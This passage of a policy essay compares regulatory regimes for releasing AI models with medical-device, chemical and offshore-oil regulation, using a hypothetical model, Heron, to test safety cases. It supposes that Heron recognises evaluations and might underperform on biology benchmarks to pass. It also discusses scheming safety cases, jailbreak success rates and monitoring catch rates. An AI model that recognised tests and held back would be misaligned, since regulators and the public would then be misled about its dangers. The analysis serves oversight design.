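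Figueroa and colleagues find that rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions give the firm no reason to look for harm. When the expected harm is small or moderate, the regulator allows products it knows nothing about, so a firm that reveals a danger is only fined for it. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. A firm could avoid the ban by revealing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all of its profit. To encourage firms to investigate, a legislature would have to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

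In the model, a firm in a winner-takes-all race spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, but several competing firms together may still find more.

These results are theoretical and concern products that makers cannot easily modify once they discover the harm. That describes asbestos better than an AI model, which its developer can retrain. But companies under the old chemicals law had a similar reason not to test.

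The formula also assumes that a review identifies every unsafe product. If it caught only half of them, waiting would prevent only half of the expected harm, which is 5.3 in the last row of the table, and release would again be the better choice. If the six months are mostly spent waiting for a reviewer, the public goes without the product for the full period and learns very little.

Some dangers become visible only after release. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on 193 high-risk medical devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. The researchers found few features of the devices or trials that would have predicted which devices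 would fail.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the general problem of regulating an activity when more information about its effects on others arrives only after somebody undertakes it, by which time it is hard to undo. A regulator therefore has to consider both how much it would learn from a release and what it could still do with that knowledge.

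For an AI model, it also matters who would have to wait. Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. Commey assumes, without claiming to have measured it, that well-resourced attackers would find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. At those rates, about 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one after a year, so withholding the model would then be delaying a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

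Attackers with few resources may have no substitute for a released model, and nobody can recall published weights. Commey finds that either factor can make controlled access a better policy than release. To apply the formula to an AI model, a regulator should count only the harm that release would add to what attackers could already do.

Regulators and developers may also have an option between full release and no release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders and finds that, across the range of costs it examined, giving a new model to defenders first is better than releasing it to everyone at once. The head start is useful only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers get the model or a substitute. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos to infrastructure operators first.

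### Why courts rarely review a failure to act

The choice of default also affects who can take a regulator to court. In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to stop the states from using certain drugs for lethal injections. They argued that the FDA had approved the drugs as medicines but not for executions, and that untrained staff might cause a painful death. The FDA refused to intervene. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal.

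The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a judge how to use its staff and which cases it is likely to win. When an agency declines to act, it does not coerce anybody, so a judge has no exercise of power to examine. The Court also compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges. It contrasted such inaction with an earlier case about a highway through a park in Memphis, in which courts could review the government's "affirmative act of approval" under a law with clear conditions.

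Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a law on union elections under which the labour secretary "shall" investigate a member's complaint and sue if there was probable cause to believe somebody had broken the law. Courts could review the secretary's refusal to sue. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but objected that the majority had created its presumption "out of whole cloth". He would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it.

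Critics of an inactive agency may also be unable to sue. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has severely limited who has standing to challenge the government's failure to act.

Under self-certification, notification or voluntary consultation, people who believe a product is dangerous have little chance of forcing a regulator to act against it. Licensing requires the regulator to make a decision, which either side can challenge in court, as the lawsuits over the EPA's decisions on new chemicals show. Court review makes it harder for officials to refuse a licence for political reasons, although preparing for lawsuits can slow an agency down.

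An applicant who receives no decision is in a weaker position. Federal law lets a court order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but the court would normally order the agency to make a decision, not to grant the licence.

If the commerce secretary chose not to suspend a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act, probably no one could challenge that choice in court unless Congress had also specified when the secretary had to act. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

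### The 510(k) route for medical devices

A regulator can also rule on every product without deciding whether the product is safe. This is how most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market.

Congress created the system in 1976, after women who used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, suffered serious infections and in some cases died. The riskiest new devices, such as replacement heart valves, would need *premarket approval*, a form of licensing in which the FDA must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Older devices could stay on sale until the FDA called them in for review. Congress also gave new devices an easier route to market, so that the makers of older ones would not have a monopoly in the meantime.

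The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the food and drug law. A company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell a device and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. If the FDA agrees, it *clears* the device.

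According to figures from the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) notification. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) process and approved 32 through premarket approval.

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested, concluded that clearance is not a finding that a device is safe. At most, it means the device is as safe as its predicate, and in many cases nobody had individually assessed the predicate's safety either.

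Since 1990 the predicate can be a device that was cleared through the 510(k) route after 1976, so small differences can add up. If ten successive catheters were each 5% stiffer than the one before, the last would be 63% stiffer than the original, although no reviewer would have compared two catheters that differed by more than 5%.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang (2023) traced the predicates of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and those devices' own predicates, through a network of 50 devices in 15 FDA categories. The network included forceps, freezing probes and a surgical dissector in a category for gauze. The researchers concluded that the 510(k) process allows large jumps in complexity when a company combines features of several familiar devices. They did not show that this made the robot unsafe.

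An all-metal hip implant from DePuy harmed patients after the FDA cleared it in 2008. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the FDA cleared it because each of its three main features resembled an earlier device, although no earlier device had combined all three. The chain of predicates led back to three hip implants from before 1976, which surgeons had stopped using long ago because patients so often needed a second operation. DePuy later recalled its implant because of frequent second operations and concerns that metal particles were getting into patients' tissue.

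*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had the most serious kind of recall, where the FDA sees a high probability of grave harm or death, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 had a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as comparable devices without such a predicate. The new devices may have inherited a weakness in the predicate's design, or some types of device may be more dangerous than the matching could account for.

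The 510(k) route also has defenders. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro 2014) describes it as the right approach for most devices. Full approval for several thousand devices a year would need far more reviewers. The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the route but did not think unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. It noted that long use of the older devices gives some confidence in them.

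*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that 32.0% of approved devices have a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6% of cleared ones. Approval probably isn't the cause, since it is required for the devices most able to kill a patient when they fail. But the comparison shows that a thorough review before sale still leaves a good deal of risk.

Reform has been slow. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists advice on how to choose a predicate as "under construction". Meanwhile, the agency reduced its workload in June 2026 by ending the requirement for 510(k) submissions for thirteen categories of well-understood, low-risk devices, according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA to Drop 510(k) Requirements for Certain Low-Risk Devices*.

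A review of AI models could develop the same weakness. Developers often release an improved version within months, and reviewers could save time by examining only what had changed. After several such reviews, the latest model might never have been assessed as a whole.

### Approval and lawsuits

The difference between clearance and approval also affects whether injured patients can sue. Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defective wire was the likely cause. Medtronic had brought the wire to market through the 510(k) route in 1982, and the FDA had warned in its letter that clearance did not mean it endorsed the wire's safety.

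In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Medtronic argued that federal law blocked Lohr's claim over a pacemaker wire, because a 1976 statute forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court let her case go ahead. The FDA had compared the wire with older products but had not required any particular design, so a state court could not contradict a federal design requirement.

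Charles Riegel's device, by contrast, had received premarket approval. It was a Medtronic catheter that burst in his artery during heart surgery in 1996, after his doctor had inflated it beyond the limit on the label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 that the approval barred his claims that the design and labelling were unsafe. The FDA had found the catheter's specifications acceptable and did not allow Medtronic to change them without permission, so a jury verdict that the design was defective would in effect have imposed a different requirement. The Court left open whether a patient could sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules.

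A company that goes through the stricter review may gain legal protection that competitors with lighter clearance lack. Patients gain a more thorough check before sale but can lose the chance of compensation if that check fails. They may also lose a source of information, since lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal documents that regulators have never seen.

A licence does not always protect its holder from lawsuits. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, contrast *Riegel* with *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held 6–3 that FDA approval of a drug and its label did not shield the manufacturer from lawsuits. The device statute has a clause that overrides state requirements, and the prescription drug statute has no equivalent.

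Henry and colleagues model a company that tests a product before release and learns more about it afterwards. They find that approval should block lawsuits only when the product brings large benefits to people other than the company. For example, the maker of a vaccine that slows an epidemic cannot charge everyone who avoids infection, so the threat of lawsuits might deter it from developing the vaccine. Where such benefits are small, the threat usefully discourages companies from pursuing risky products. By this reasoning, there is a good case for protecting drug makers, yet the Supreme Court gave the protection to device makers because of the wording of the statutes.

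If Congress licensed AI models, it would face the same choice between letting people sue the developer of an approved model that had harmed them and treating the government's approval as a defence. The FRONTIER Act already gives a limited protection of this kind to the private verifiers who assess a developer's safeguards.

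## What would happen to an AI safety case under each arrangement

A safety case has to explain why test results support the claim that an AI model is safe. If the explanation has a gap, the consequences depend on who reads the safety case and what that reader can do about the gap.

### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. In a long safety case, the main claim rests on several smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

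Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model called Heron. The company claims that Heron, used through its servers, gives nobody more help in making a biological weapon than they could already get from textbooks, search engines and older models. Its safety case contains three lines of argument for this claim.

| Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron knows too little to be much help | Novices using Heron planned laboratory work no better than novices using a search engine | The company tested the March version, then trained Heron further, partly on laboratory problems, and wants to release the May version |
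| Safeguards block dangerous answers | Specialists trying to get forbidden answers succeeded in 2% of attempts | In 8% of test transcripts, Heron wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test |
| Monitoring catches people who get past the safeguards | The monitoring system flagged 90% of the dangerous conversations that staff had planted | Real attackers may be harder to spot |

The company can multiply the last two results only if the two protections fail independently. In that case, if 2% of attempts beat the safeguards and the monitoring misses 10% of those, 0.2% of attempts, or one in 500, succeed unnoticed. But a disguised request might get past both protections. If the monitoring misses half of the attempts that beat the safeguards, the figure rises to 1%. The company tested the two protections separately, so its evidence is compatible with either figure, and it has to argue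 for the one it uses. Feakins and colleagues complain that some AI safety cases attach test results directly to a claim with no argument.

Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn a safety case's conclusion a *defeater*. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, a customer might get usable instructions from Heron. Others, such as the old test version and Heron's recognition of tests, remove the reason for believing a claim that may still be true. The company can deal with the old version by repeating its tests. It has no standard remedy for test recognition, which could make Heron seem less able or more cautious than it would be with a real customer. The company could compare the transcripts that mention a test with the rest, but Heron may also recognise tests without mentioning them.

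### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

On 6 July 1988 a disaster on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the platform had no procedure for shift handovers and that workers often ignored its work permit system. His 106 recommendations included compulsory safety cases, according to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*. Enforcement moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The new safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of them.

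Under current British rules, the operator of a production platform must normally send the regulator its safety case at least six months before starting work, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. The operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has taken suitable measures. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses.

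Before making a material change, the operator must submit a revised safety case, normally three months in advance, and wait again for acceptance. It must also review the whole case at least every five years. If the regulator orders revisions and does not accept the result, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. British offshore law thus licenses the platform, but it requires only notification for an individual well. The operator gives at least 21 days' notice before drilling and may go ahead unless the regulator objects.

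The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, is a notorious example of a failed safety case. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's safety case, which the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

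Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. It missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes that danger as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

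Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Haddon-Cave's findings were similar. Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. Either way, accident rates would be weak evidence, because governments tend to require safety cases from industries that are already dangerous. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the worry about confirmation bias seriously and consider it an open question whether safety cases work and are worth their cost.

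### The state of AI safety cases

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in earnest in 2024. Feakins et al. trace much of the later work to two papers from that year, by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al., which cited the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The UK's AI Security Institute then built templates for specific dangers, such as hacking.

At least twelve developers have published frameworks that describe how they assess catastrophic risks in general, but full safety cases for particular models are harder to find. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and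 its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on the safety case. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests. But they found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company also did not say how long its conclusion would hold, even though developers work to improve some of the abilities it said Gemini lacked.

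The reviewers also rejected the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update exceeded it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

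Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases leave out much of what makes the method useful elsewhere. Engineers normally begin by listing hazards and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They remove or reduce the hazards as they design the system, and record who accepts the remaining risk. People who write AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that tests did not reveal a dangerous ability. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests only confirm this. At Heron's company, an early hazard analysis would have raised the question of whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

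Some of the difference arises because engineers specify in advance what an aircraft control system will do, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. Their template therefore allows for comparisons with existing systems and continual updates.

AI now writes some safety case documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a good safety case may therefore no longer be evidence that the people who produced it understand the system. It proposes that whoever decides on a release should have to show that they can explain the safety case, predict how the system would behave and identify what they do not understand. The researchers worked through two scenarios and designed questions to test this, but have not yet tried the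 questions on a decision-maker.

### Heron under self-certification

If the company certifies Heron itself, its staff may be the only people who see the file. An engineer who checks the test logs will notice that the tests used the March version. Someone has to read the transcripts to find the signs of test recognition. The engineer can argue for a delay, but the managers decide. They may reply that the previous model has been on sale for a year without incident, much as the people responsible for the Nimrod relied on its 30 years of flying.

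Customers can do little to check an AI developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work beside people. The company would benefit from having the AI developer's safety case when making its own, but the researchers found that frontier developers do not make their safety cases available.

Under laws such as California's, Heron's company would also have to publish a framework and could be fined for breaking it. The March tests would satisfy a promise only to test "before release", but not a promise to test the exact version released. After an update to Heron, the company would have to do only what its framework requires and file any reports required by law.

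### Heron under voluntary consultation

Now suppose the company takes Heron to a government testing office such as CAISI. If it hands over the May version with the safeguards removed, the testers have a good chance of noticing how much better Heron has become at laboratory work. If it only sends a summary of its own results, they may never learn which version it tested. Either way, they could easily miss the test-recognition problem, since Heron may recognise the government's tests too.

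The officials can ask for new tests, but the company can refuse, as some crop developers did when the FDA asked them for data. It can also release Heron while the officials wait for an answer. Even if the company does everything they ask, a letter saying they have no further questions covers only the version they reviewed. When the company retrains Heron in August, customers may keep relying on the letter even though no official has seen the new version.

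### Heron and a paid certifier

A certifier's findings depend on what it is asked to check. An auditor who only checks that the company followed its own procedures, as Illinois will require, could still discover that the company had tested an old version by comparing the version number in the test logs with the one on the release. TÜV's auditors could have caught PIP in a similar way, by comparing the gel it bought with the breast implants it made. To judge the argument itself, a certifier would have to read transcripts and look for counterexamples, which took the Google DeepMind reviewers three months of part-time work.

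If the law requires a certificate for release, the certifier can stop the release by refusing to issue one, which the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers could not do. A company that is refused may look for a more lenient certifier, unless the law prevents this.

When the company updates Heron, it may be unclear whether the certificate still applies. The EU's rule for high-risk AI systems exempts planned and documented changes from a new assessment. Under a similar rule, the company might describe monthly retraining as planned. To certify Heron on that basis, the certifier would have to assess both the model and the limits within which the company may change it.

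### Heron with a deadline and release by default

Suppose the regulator has 30 days to object, and on day 5 an official notices that the tests used the March version and asks the company to repeat them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations of this kind. The results would therefore arrive on about day 33, after the company became free to release Heron. The official could prevent this by objecting formally or, if the law allows it, by declaring the file incomplete and restarting the review period, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

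Test recognition is even harder to resolve by a deadline, because nobody knows how long a solution would take. On day 30 the official would have a serious doubt but no evidence of harm. Under a law like the original US chemicals act, which generally required some evidence of risk before the regulator could demand tests, that doubt might not be enough to stop the release.

If every update needed a fresh 30-day notice, a company that changed Heron monthly would nearly always be waiting. If no update needed one, customers would soon be using a model the regulator had never reviewed. Requiring notice only for material changes is a reasonable compromise, but the company would be the first to judge which changes are material.

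### Heron and a licence

Under licensing, the regulator can delay the release until the company has tested the May version, without having to show that anything is wrong with it. But someone at the agency still has to notice that the May version hasn't been tested. In the case of the 737 MAX, key FAA engineers did not notice that Boeing's safety assessment described an outdated version of the plane's software.

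Test recognition requires a harder decision, because the company may be unable to remove the doubt however much it spends. British safety law requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to rule out release, and they see the British principle as a way around this. A regulator would still have to decide what is proportionate for Heron. It could also license the model only for customers the company has vetted, and reconsider when there is evidence from real use.

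The agency could copy the offshore rules for updates, requiring the company to have a revised safety case accepted before each material change and to notify the agency of smaller ones. If acceptance took three months, a company that usually made a material change every month would have to combine several changes in one application. The law would need an exception for urgent repairs. Otherwise, if somebody found a new way around Heron's safeguards, the company might have to wait for permission to fix it.

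### Where the comparison with other products breaks down

The GRAS exemption depends on experts agreeing that an ingredient is safe, but AI experts have no comparable agreement about models. Google DeepMind described part of its evidence as expert consensus and cited two works, but the outside reviewers concluded that the works supported at most a weaker claim. GRAS evidence must also be largely public, but a full account of Heron's biological tests could help someone make a weapon.

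Drug companies also hold most of the evidence about their products, but a university can buy a drug and run its own trial. Outsiders who buy access to Heron get it with the safeguards on and cannot search the company's logs for signs of misuse. The EU code therefore asks companies to let qualified outside evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code also has companies send the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five would often be too few to expose Heron's problem. If 8% of transcripts mention a test, the chance that none of the five does is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. With 50 samples, it falls to about 1.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would have to suspect that five weren't enough.

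Lee and colleagues note that changes to a model after release can also undermine the safety cases of other companies, which may build products on the model but can't control when its developer changes it. The EU code asks each developer to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its own safety justification would no longer hold. Heron's company could list further training on laboratory work. If a deliberate change then undermined the justification, the company would have to finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market, but it would not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

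A licence to release Heron would come too late to address dangers that arise before release, such as misuse by employees, theft of the weights or break-ins during tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests requiring a safety case before large training runs. This safety case would cover the expected abilities and risks, the security of the weights and the planned tests, and it would have to rely heavily on forecasts.

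If the company publishes Heron's weights, two of its three arguments fail, because people can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on computers that nobody monitors. The remaining argument, about Heron's limited knowledge, would have to hold for every later modification, including those by people with better tools than the company's testers had. Nearly all of the harm in the release-or-wait calculation would be irreversible.

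### When a new model may rely on an old one

Repeating every test for every version would be wasteful when little has changed. The EU code lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
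- the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies for a risk, the company does not need independent outsiders to evaluate it for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months.

The May version of Heron would probably not qualify by comparison with the March version, because the extra training on laboratory problems is directly relevant to biological weapons. The company would have a much better case if it had only improved Heron's Portuguese, although it should check that the safeguards also work in Portuguese. But the benchmarks are open to the same doubt as the other tests. If Heron underperformed whenever it recognised a biology benchmark, the two versions could get the same score even though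 one had become more dangerous.

The code also sets loose conditions for which models can serve as a reference. A model can qualify if it has completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. It can also qualify without this if it was on the market before the Commission published the code, and the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The FDA's 510(k) route has a similar weakness, because the oldest medical devices in its chains of comparison never had a full review. A company cannot use a rival's closed model as a reference, because the company must have access to the weights and everything else required for a full assessment.

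The code seems better protected than the 510(k) route against long chains of small changes. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled an older one has not completed the full process, so it should not become a reference itself. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the skipped parts of the assessment. In the meantime, people may be using a newer model whose main safety argument no longer holds.

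Even a sound comparison shows only that the new model is about as safe as the old one. Lee and colleagues note that many of the human and automated systems developers use as baselines were never formally certified. A regulator should therefore accept an argument from similarity only if someone has assessed the older model in full, the developer knows what has changed, and the tests could detect a change that matters.

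### Whether licensing would fix weak tests in law

The Heron example gives opponents of early licensing a good argument. Suppose a statute required every model to score below a set mark on a named biology test. Heron might pass by holding back, and the regulator would have to license it even after learning that the model had recognised the test. Other developers could train their models to score just below the mark. A company that invented a better test would still have to run the old one, and only the legislature could change the rule.

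Feakins and colleagues object on similar grounds to a 2024 suggestion that regulators turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. They see safety cases as part of a style of regulation that sets a goal and lets each company show how it has met that goal. A licensing law could work this way by requiring an acceptable safety case without naming any tests. The regulator could then reject evidence that had become unconvincing, but it would also have more freedom to refuse a licence for political reasons.

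Weak tests are a problem without licensing too, since a certifier or a voluntary testing office would look at the same scores. But a company can abandon a bad test in a day, while a legislature may take decades to improve on one, as the US Congress did before it required controlled studies of drugs. A licensing law for AI could reduce this delay by making the regulator reconsider at fixed intervals which tests it accepts. Offshore operators review their safety cases at least every five years, but a five-year interval would be far too long for AI models.
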